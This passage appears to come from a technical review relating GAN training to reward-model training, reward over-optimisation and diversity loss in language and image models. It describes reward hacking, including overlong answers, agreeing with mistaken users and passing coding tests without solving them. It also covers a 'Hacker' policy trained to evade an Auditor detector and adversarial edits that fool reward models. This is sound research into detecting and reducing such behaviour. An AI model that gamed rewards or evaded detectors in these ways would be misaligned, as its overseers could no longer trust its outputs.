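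Recent work still finds such differences. *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025) compared real faces with those from Progressive GAN and StyleGAN. Each generator had its own frequency pattern, and the gap from real faces generally grew at higher frequencies. These GANs date from 2017 and 2018, so the comparison doesn't show how closely a newer one such as R3GAN would match real faces. Compressing the pictures or adding noise also left characteristic frequency patterns, so an unusual pattern doesn't always mean that a generator made the picture.

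Image generators without a discriminator also make high-frequency errors. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a study of modern text-to-image models, cites findings by Corvi and colleagues that diffusion models often produce too much high-frequency content. A weak discriminator therefore can't be the only cause of these errors.

A detector also has an easier task than a discriminator, because it trains on finished pictures, while a discriminator trains on pictures that keep changing in response to its scores. A detector's success therefore doesn't prove that the generator's discriminator missed the same difference. A more informative test is to add the detector to the generator's training and see whether the generator corrects the flaw.

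Jung and Keuper proposed adding a second discriminator that receives only an image's frequency profile. They reported much more realistic frequencies without a worse FID. Schwarz and colleagues then took trained StyleGAN2 models, trained them further with the extra discriminator, and measured how accurately a separate frequency classifier could tell real images from generated ones. A perfect generator would reduce the classifier's accuracy to 50%.

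| Pictures | Classifier accuracy before | Accuracy after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 1,024 pixels | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Dogs, 512 pixels | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Cats, 256 pixels | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |

On faces, the excess at the highest frequencies remained. The two groups disagreed about this partly because they averaged differently. Jung and Keuper averaged the logarithms of the power, which gives less weight to pictures with very strong peaks, while Schwarz and colleagues took the logarithm of the average power.

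The results for dogs show that a discriminator designed to detect a flaw can greatly reduce it while considerably worsening FID. The results for faces show that the flaw can remain even with such a discriminator. The extra discriminator receives only a summary of each picture, and many very different pictures share the same summary. Its feedback can therefore indicate that the frequencies are wrong, but gives the generator little guidance on how to correct them without spoiling the picture.

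## Policies trained against a fixed reward model

If a discriminator stopped learning, the generator could exploit its flaws indefinitely. Language model developers often create a similar situation on purpose. They train a reward model on human judgements, freeze it, and then train a policy to score highly on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give fixed discriminators and fixed reward models as examples of the same problem, in which too much optimisation against a learned measure eventually harms the real goal.

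### Learning a reward model from comparisons

It is hard to write a formula for a good answer. Asking people for preferences or demonstrations is much more straightforward, as Yu, Wan and colleagues point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey. The usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. A starting model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people choose the better answer in each pair.
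2. A reward model learns to predict those choices. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score *r*.
3. The developers freeze the reward model. The policy, which begins as a copy of the starting model, writes new answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The second step relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

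$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each should win half the time. A lead of 1 point corresponds to winning 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, but those choices are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two projects in which annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

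This loss has the same form as R3GAN's paired loss, with the preferred answer in place of the real picture and the rejected answer in place of the generated one. But a discriminator compares the generator's output with real data, and the generator has to match the full variety of that data. A reward model usually compares two model-written answers, and its score doesn't require the policy to match the variety of any dataset. The exact correspondence with GANs that Yu and colleagues describe applies to rewards learned from demonstrations, where the reward model keeps learning alongside the policy.

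A language policy also receives less information than an image generator. Words are discrete, so the reward model's gradient can't pass back through them as it does through pixels. The policy learns only from scores, much like an individual in an evolving population.

### The best policy with and without a penalty

Suppose a policy can give three answers, all equally likely at the start, and the reward model scores them 2, 1.9 and 1. The average score starts at 1.63. Moving any probability from the other answers to the first raises the average, so the best policy gives the first answer every time, even though the second is almost as good.

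The order-of-play argument also applies to a policy trained against a fixed reward model, but it leads to a different conclusion. Without a penalty, collapse is the solution to the policy's optimization problem, whereas a collapsed GAN generator has failed to reach the solution of its game.

Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model. If π₀(*y*) is the starting probability of answer *y* and π(*y*) is its current probability, training maximises

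$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must leave the total unchanged. This requires *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) to be the same for every answer, which gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

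where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. (*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a longer derivation.) Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

In the example, the starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out. With β = 1, the three weights are *e*² = 7.39, *e*<sup>1.9</sup> = 6.69 and *e*¹ = 2.72, so the probabilities are about 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16. The average score is 1.80 and the penalty is 0.08, for a total of 1.72. Always giving the first answer would score 2 but incur a penalty of 1.10, for a total of 0.90.

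A weaker penalty changes the result quickly:

| β | Answer scoring 2 | Answer scoring 1.9 | Answer scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) explain this collapse in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If two answers start out equally likely, the ratio of their final probabilities is *e* raised to the difference in scores divided by β, so a small lead in score can become a large lead in probability. They also point out that equal rewards don't correct an initial imbalance. If two correct answers earn the same reward but the starting model gives one 100 times as often as the other, the ratio stays at 100 to 1 for any value of β.

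*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every output some probability, so does the best penalised policy, and it describes this as preventing mode collapse. Both this result and the seemingly opposite one above are correct. At β = 0.01, the second answer still has a probability above zero, but it would appear about once in 20,000 attempts.

According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising the average reward creates the pressure to narrow, and the penalty only opposes that pressure. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that common outcomes earn less. The probabilities then become proportional to the rewards, and in the example they would be 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20. This method closely resembles fitness sharing in evolutionary computation.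 GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the rewards of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, by just enough to make all good answers equally likely.

### Narrowing and reward errors

Korbak and colleagues stress that even if the scores matched human preferences perfectly, the best unpenalised policy would still collapse, giving only the highest-scoring answer.

If the reward model mistakenly scores the third answer 3 instead of 1, a policy trained without a penalty gives only that answer, which is the worst. With β = 1, it gives the worst answer 59% of the time, and the true average falls to 1.39, below the 1.63 it had before training. The policy narrows in both versions of the example, but it gets worse only when the scores are wrong. The mistaken score is an exploited blind spot, because the policy could have given better answers but was trained toward the worst one.

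The two problems need different remedies. A more accurate reward model would fix the second example but not the first, and a bonus for variety might do the reverse. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for image, video and other generators, also treats mode collapse and reward hacking as separate problems. They often occur together, because a policy that finds one error in the reward model may produce little except outputs that exploit it.

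### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how much harm reward errors do. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

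They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n*, draws *n* answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

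with different values of *a* and *b* for each method. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back at its starting level by twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so the decline was slower. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

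Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise both follow bell curves, optimisation partly selects for noise, so the gold score rises more slowly, but still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout that data, a reward model could learn to favour length and keep rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

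"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that, in its experiments, the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The paper warns that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

Over-optimisation can also occur when a policy is trained directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these direct methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality.

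Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, a relationship Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to that square root, it would be only 40% larger with 300,000 comparisons than with 600.

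Their explanation treats choosing an answer as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, and the best of that many draws exceeds the average by at most about √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations. The distance a policy can usefully move from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence, therefore grows only with the logarithm of *M*.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root (*R*² of 0.990 versus 0.992), though the square root was clearly better for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-*n* and a reweighting of existing answers, but did not train policies. As in the 2022 experiments, the gold standard was a model, so neither study measures errors human judges would make.

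### Reward models hardened against attack

One way to reduce exploitable errors in a reward model is to search for them before training the policy. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked reward models, retrained them to resist the attacks, and then used the frozen models to train Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

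Most of the attacks began with an answer that people had rejected and edited it until it outscored the answer they had preferred. Each attack had up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates per round. A separate attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score rose.

The retraining combined several methods. One penalised the reward model whenever an edited answer scored higher than the original. Another slightly shifted the numbers representing each word, in the direction that most increased the model's loss, and trained the model to judge correctly despite the shift. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter reward model at medium training strength. The average number of rounds counts each failed attack as 512 rounds.

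| Attack | Success before hardening (average rounds) | Success after (average rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple spelling and word edits | 93% (98) | 63% (276) |
| Word swaps guided by the model's gradient | 95% (94) | 65% (272) |
| Word swaps that fit the context | 99% (49) | 97% (83) |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

No method made the reward model fully robust, and swaps that fit the context still nearly always succeeded. Resistance to one attack also didn't reliably carry over to others. For example, the training that shifted word representations did little against inserted sentences. This resembles focusing in coevolution, where individuals improve only against the opponents they meet.

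Even so, hardening helped the policies. Those trained on hardened reward models drifted less from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per word fragment, and stronger hardening reduced the drift further. Tamber and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Policies trained on hardened reward models won about 46% of comparisons with policies trained on the ordinary reward model and lost 39% to 43%, depending on settings. The differences were statistically significant but small.

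The most strongly hardened reward model predicted held-out preferences slightly worse than the ordinary one, but the judge still preferred the policy trained against it. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore does not fully predict how well it withstands optimisation. The evidence for less reward hacking is indirect, because less drift could simply mean less optimisation, and the judge was another language model that may share some of the reward model's errors. Tamber and colleagues did not report how varied the policies' answers were.

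### Penalising only the doubtful scores

The usual KL penalty applies equally whether the reward is accurate or not. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty is needed only where the reward is wrong. Its method for training image generators ranks each batch of images by the reward used in training and again by two other reward models. If an image ranks far higher on the first than on the others, the method treats its reward as suspect. It applies the penalty only to the most suspect images, about 10% of each batch.

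The method also periodically replaces the starting model in the penalty with the current policy, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress. It multiplies the learning signal for above-average images by their distance from the most similar image in the group, which favours images that are both good and unusual.

He et al. tested GARDO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. In one test, the reward depended on whether images contained the right objects in the right numbers and positions. The table also gives scores from HPSv3, a learned measure of human preference that was not used in training, and a measure of how much images for the same prompt differ.

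| Training | Task reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the task reward of unpenalised training and damaged image quality much less. It reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, since the HPSv3 score still fell below its starting value. Penalising every image gave the best HPSv3 score but a much lower task reward, though that run also left out a normalisation step. The rewards in these tests were fixed rules for checking objects or reading text, not models trained on human comparisons.

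The fourth and fifth rows support treating narrowing as a separate problem. The selective penalty recovered some of the lost diversity, but only the diversity term raised it above its starting value. The formula for the best policy suggests why a separate term is needed. If every image were penalised and training reached the optimum before each replacement of the starting model, each round would multiply the probabilities by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> again. Ten rounds at β = 1 would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1, so the policy would keep narrowing.

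### Lost diversity in trained language models

Other training steps also narrow the range of a language model's answers, and one of them may narrow it more than reward training does. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through each stage of training after the initial training on text. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

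| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from comparisons | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93% |

The models lost the most diversity during imitation, before any reward was involved. The examples Think imitated came from only two other models. Reinforcement learning had a small effect on average, even though it used no KL penalty. On one test of school-level maths problems, however, it reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's level.

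Olmo 3 doesn't directly test the theory of fixed reward models, because it didn't use one. Its comparisons trained the policy directly, and its reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check. The theory also describes the policy that training converges to, not how close training gets in a given number of steps. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Kirk and colleagues, who found less variety after training with a learned reward model, both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts.

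Losing some diversity is useful, because some of it comes from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in diversity remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, 16 stories from the base model were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories, while 16 from the trained models were equivalent to about 2.6. A language-model judge nevertheless chose the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

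Different models may also be converging on the same answers. In an experiment reported in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each answered open-ended prompts 50 times. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average; if each model had its own distinct answers, they would all have come from one. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that much of the similarity arises because the models are answering the same prompt, though some remained after they allowed for this. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increases variety, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

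### Which lessons from GANs apply

A policy trained against a fixed reward model cannot cycle as a GAN does, because cycling requires an opponent that responds, and the reward model stays the same as the policy changes. Large or noisy steps can still make the policy jitter.

The Dirac-GAN illustrates the difference. Suppose the discriminator's slope is frozen at −1 and the generator starts at θ = 1, with the real data at 0. The generator moves left at a constant speed, passes the data, and never stops. Its score rises the whole time, while its distance from the data first shrinks and then grows, much as the gold score first rises and then falls. A penalty of *c*(θ − 1)²/2 for leaving the starting point stops it at 1 − 1/*c*. With *c* = 1 it stops at the data, but with *c* = 0.5 it stops at −1, as far from the data as it began. Choosing the right penalty requires knowing where the data are,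 which can't be determined from a fixed score.

Collapse also lasts longer than in a GAN, because a frozen reward model keeps giving the same answer a high score, while a discriminator eventually lowers the score of whatever the generator overproduces. Relativism disappears, however, because a given score means the same thing throughout training, even if it is wrong.

A policy can undergo something close to loss of gradient. A common training method scores a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the standard deviation. If the outputs are nearly identical, their scores are too, and the division magnifies meaningless differences. Scores of 0.899 and 0.901 then have the same effect as scores of 0 and 1. An evolving population with equal scores drifts at random, but this policy is trained on the noise as if it were a real preference. Leaving out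 the division reduced reward hacking slightly in work by He and colleagues.

Two remedies carry over well. The first is to judge several samples together, as minibatch discrimination and packing do. A reward model that scores answers one at a time can't detect a lack of variety, and GARDO addresses this by comparing images within a group. The second is the gradient penalty, which resembles hardening a reward model because both limit how much a small change to the input can raise the score. Training against a frozen reward model has no rotation to damp, so the benefit comes from removing steep slopes that a policy could climb. Retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs could correct errors that hardening missed, but it would also bring back an opponent that responds to the policy.

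## Policies and reward models trained against each other

Developers can also keep training the reward model while the policy learns. Under one condition, the pair is then exactly a GAN.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from examples of an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that one version of it is the same procedure as GAN training, provided the discriminator has this form:

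$$D(\tau) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}e^{r(\tau)}}{\frac{1}{Z}e^{r(\tau)} + q(\tau)}$$

Here τ is one complete output, such as a robot's sequence of movements or all the words of an answer, and *r*(τ) is its learned reward. (Finn and colleagues use a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed.) Dividing by *Z* makes the values of *e*<sup>*r*(τ)</sup> add up to 1 over all possible outputs, so the top line is an estimate of how likely the expert is to produce τ. The remaining term, *q*(τ), is the probability that the policy produces τ.

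This has the same form as the best possible discriminator in any GAN, *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the density of real data and *b* is the density of generated data. But it needs to learn only *a*, because the program can calculate *b*. A language model gives the probability of any answer as the product of the probabilities of its words. Most image generators can't calculate the probability of a picture.

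Finn and colleagues showed that once *Z* has its best value, the discriminator's ordinary GAN loss changes the reward in exactly the same direction as inverse reinforcement learning does. For the policy, they added together the two generator losses that Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}[\log(1 - D(\tau)) - \log D(\tau)]$$

In the ratio (1 − *D*)/*D* the denominators cancel, leaving *Zq*(τ)/*e*<sup>*r*(τ)</sup>. The loss is therefore

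$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}[r(\tau)] - H(q) + \log Z, \qquad H(q) = -\sum_\tau q(\tau)\log q(\tau)$$

Because log *Z* does not depend on the policy, lowering this loss means raising the policy's average reward plus its entropy, *H*(*q*). Entropy is higher when the policy spreads probability more evenly over its outputs, so at the same average reward, a more varied policy has a lower loss.

Suppose the expert gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%. The learned rewards are then log 0.8 and log 0.2, or −0.22 and −1.61.

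| Policy | Average reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| always A | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| A 80%, B 20% | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A 50%, B 50% | −0.92 | 0.69 | −0.22 |

The policy would earn the most reward by giving A every time, but the total is highest when it matches the expert. A KL penalty of strength β = 1 gives the same result when the starting model gives every output equal probability.

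An ordinary discriminator also rewards variety, but only while it keeps learning. Suppose a discriminator is trained to its optimum against a policy that gives A and B equally often. Its score, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for A and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for B. If the developer freezes the discriminator there, the best policy gives only A. In the special form, *q*(τ) changes at every policy step, so A's score falls as A becomes more common, and the policy settles at 80% A. Once the reward is correct, it never has to change. Finn and colleagues suggested that this could make training much more stable, but they ran no experiments.

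The special form has practical drawbacks. Yu and colleagues explain that scoring whole sequences makes the estimates very noisy, so a later method, AIRL, applies the same idea to single actions. The entropy term also doesn't guarantee that a policy covers everything the expert does. Finn and colleagues expected that an adversarially trained policy with too little capacity would cover fewer modes but make each output realistic.

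*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) had already drawn an analogy between GANs and imitation. It uses an ordinary discriminator that leaves out *q*(τ), as do most of the recent systems below. Any reward for variety that such a discriminator gives the policy therefore depends on continued updates.

### Frozen and updated discriminators compared

The main argument for updating a reward model is that the model makes its worst errors on answers unlike its training data, and a policy in training keeps producing such answers. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes several methods that train the two together for this reason.

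The most direct comparison is in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trained small "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from about 200,000 of its answers. A discriminator, trained with the same paired loss as R3GAN, learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt. The discriminator's score was the student's reward.

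In the version with a frozen discriminator, the student first learned to copy the teacher's answers in one pass through the data. The discriminator then trained for two passes against that unchanging student and was frozen. Within about 300 steps of training on the discriminator's score, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from the teacher's style. When the student and discriminator trained together, Chi and colleagues saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps.

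This is good evidence that updating can remove a particular exploit. But a discriminator trained against only one student may be unusually narrow, like the tennis players who trained against slow opponents, so a frozen model with broader training might have resisted exploitation for longer. Chi and colleagues also chose which version of each student to evaluate partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, which makes excessive length harder to detect in their final scores.

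Those scores improved modestly. With GPT-4o as judge, the student with 7 billion parameters scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after copying the teacher's answers and 50.8 after adversarial training. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the score after adversarial training fell to 49.0, below copying alone, and without the student's warm-up it fell to 49.7. Chi and colleagues attribute the second drop to a discriminator that could too easily tell student from teacher, which is a case of loss of gradient.

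They also tested variety in a toy problem where the teacher's outputs form several clusters but the student can produce only a single bell curve. Copying spread the student's outputs over all the clusters, while adversarial training concentrated them on the clusters the student could reach, as Finn and colleagues had predicted. So an updated discriminator can prevent reward hacking even when the student loses some of the teacher's modes.

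*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) tests the evaluator's update and the policy's update separately. Its evaluator writes a rubric, a list of criteria for judging a set of answers. After one round of training, the researchers trained the evaluator further on either the original policy's answers or the current policy's. The current policy's answers gave larger gains, and further training on the original policy's answers could make the evaluator worse. The researchers then trained the policy with either the old evaluator or the new one, and the new one gave better results on all four writing benchmarks. The experiment shows that fresh samples help for one more round, but a single round is too short to reveal cycling or forgetting.

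Developers can also correct for a reward model's flaws without changing the model itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model periodically read the policy's outputs and wrote penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge then applied the penalties to every output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training helped for longer and ended with better results.

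Without penalties, the bad habits spread to most answers and even into the model's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored directly. The penalties still helped after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, so one round of correction was not enough. This supports continued monitoring, but not necessarily continued changes to the reward model.

### A realism score for musical accompaniment

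In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play chords along with a live melody, choosing each chord before hearing the note it would accompany. The task reward came from learned models of how well chords fit a melody, plus penalties for breaking simple rules. Policies trained on this reward tended to repeat a few safe chords.

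The researchers added a discriminator that separates the policy's chord sequences from those in a dataset of songs. They combined its realism score, −log(1 − *D*), with the task reward, weighting the two equally. They gave the discriminator only the chords. In a separate test, a discriminator that also received the melody led to less variety, perhaps because it memorised particular melody-chord pairs.

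A discriminator that learns too quickly would give every policy output nearly the same low score. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator once for every five policy updates during the first 200 policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the realism score, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeded 1. A single sequence gets a score of 1 when the discriminator gives it a 63% chance of being real. They also trained the discriminator on slightly softened labels, which made it less certain.

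The discriminator was updated 67 times during 1,000 policy updates, with only 27 of those during the last 800 policy updates. It was therefore frozen for most of the run, and was updated only when the policy had begun to fool it.

The table compares the full method with the same method without the discriminator. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord being played. The variety score estimates the effective number of distinct chord patterns.

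| Training | Harmony, test songs | Variety, test songs | Harmony, unseen collection | Variety, unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Task reward, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Task reward and discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

On the test songs, adding the discriminator closed about four fifths of the gap in variety between the task-reward policy and real music, and harmony rose slightly. Variety also increased across three random starts, from 20.9 to 25.5 on average, and with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Both versions had a KL penalty and a small entropy bonus, so those two measures had not been enough to prevent the loss of variety.

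Twelve experienced musicians then played with three unnamed systems and rated each on a five-point scale. The new method had the highest average rating for how well its harmony matched, how fast it adapted, and how much control the musician felt. Its lead over ReaLchords, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning, was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept offering the same two chords.

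The musicians' ratings can't isolate the discriminator's effect, because ReaLchords also lacked the entropy bonus and trained on only one of the three song collections. The musicians did not play with the version that differed only in the discriminator. The simulations do isolate the effect, but they only compare having a discriminator with having none. Wu and colleagues did not test a discriminator that stayed frozen throughout, so their study can't show how much of the benefit came from updating it.

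Two further tests show the limits of the realism score. Doubling its weight reduced harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 without increasing variety. Removing the rule penalties led the policy to write invalid chord sequences, even though the discriminator was still learning and no real song contains such sequences. An adaptive opponent can therefore still miss an exploit or penalise it too weakly to outweigh the other rewards.

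### A reward for reasoning

In music, sounding like the data is part of the goal, but a solution to a maths problem can resemble an expert's and still be wrong. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) found that a discriminator learned more about format than about correctness when it was trained only to separate expert solutions from the policy's own.

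They therefore relabelled each of the policy's solutions as a good example if its final answer agreed with the expert's, and as a bad one otherwise. They also added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples, so that expert style alone no longer earned a high score. On school-level maths, relabelling by final answer raised a small model's accuracy from 31% to 56%. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and adding the corrupted solutions raised it to 0.54.

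The researchers took three measures to keep training stable. They trained the discriminator on examples drawn from the 50 most recent batches. They gave it three training steps for every policy step so that it could keep up. They also clipped the reward for each word fragment to a fixed range, which limits how much the policy can gain from one badly wrong score.

They also varied how often the reward applied within a solution. The table shows accuracy on school-level maths problems:

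| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying expert solutions | 70.1% | 66.6% | 76.6% |
| Learned reward, last fragment only | 85.8% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| Learned reward, every 15 fragments | 78.8% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Learned reward, every fragment | 38.4% | 64.6% | 89.6% |
| Direct check of the final answer | 89.0% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

With one reward at the end, the method beat copying in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Only the three gains in maths were clearly larger than the margins of error. The four gains on science and medical questions were between 0.4 and 1.7 points, and Llama did worse with the method than with copying on both subjects.

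Rewarding every fragment was much less reliable. In the first column, it cut accuracy by nearly half compared with copying. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that scoring every fragment multiplies the discriminator's mistakes.

A direct check of the final answer did better than the learned reward in all nine combinations. The labels already depend on whether final answers agree, so much of the learned reward's success in maths may come from that comparison. The relabelling also means the method is no longer quite a GAN, because the discriminator should score the policy's correct solutions highly whether or not they resemble the expert's.

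The study provides little evidence on which stabilising measure worked. With another small model, accuracy was 58% without clipping and 52% to 58% with it, depending on the clipping range, so clipping made little difference. Fanconi and colleagues did not separately remove the store of old samples or the extra discriminator steps.

### A second policy that looks for exploits

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to judge whether a high reward is deserved. In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model while avoiding detection. The detector, called the Auditor, learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. In the second stage, a new policy trains on the original reward, reduced wherever the frozen Auditor flags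 a likely exploit.

They tested three kinds of reward hacking: agreeing with users who are wrong, writing overlong answers, and passing programming tests without solving the problem. The method reduced all three more than the other defences they tried, and it largely preserved or improved the usefulness of the answers. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits also helped, but less than adding the Auditor and leaving the reward model unchanged. A Hacker trained only to cheat on programming tests also agreed more often with mistaken users.

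These results support searching for errors before the final policy is trained, because the reward model and the Auditor are both frozen during that training. The experiments don't test whether a reward should change as the policy learns. Beigi and colleagues assume that a detector trained against a policy that tries to evade it will also work against one that doesn't. They acknowledge that the method may miss errors that come from the human preferences.

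### Stored samples and past opponents

A discriminator that trains only on the latest policy's outputs can forget how to detect earlier faults. For example, if a policy first invents facts and then learns to refuse instead, invented facts disappear from the discriminator's training data. The discriminator's score for them may then drift upwards, and the policy can return to inventing facts. Coevolving populations similarly lose the ability to beat extinct opponents.

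Rosin and Belew, who proposed the hall of fame in 1997, tested it on the games of Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, along with a method for choosing a strong and varied set of current opponents. The stores used with language models serve a similar purpose but keep different things:

| Archive | What it keeps | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | players that can compete again | good ones from earlier generations |
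| Fanconi and colleagues | written solutions | the 50 most recent batches |
| Beigi and colleagues | the Hacker's outputs | exploits that the Auditor still misses |

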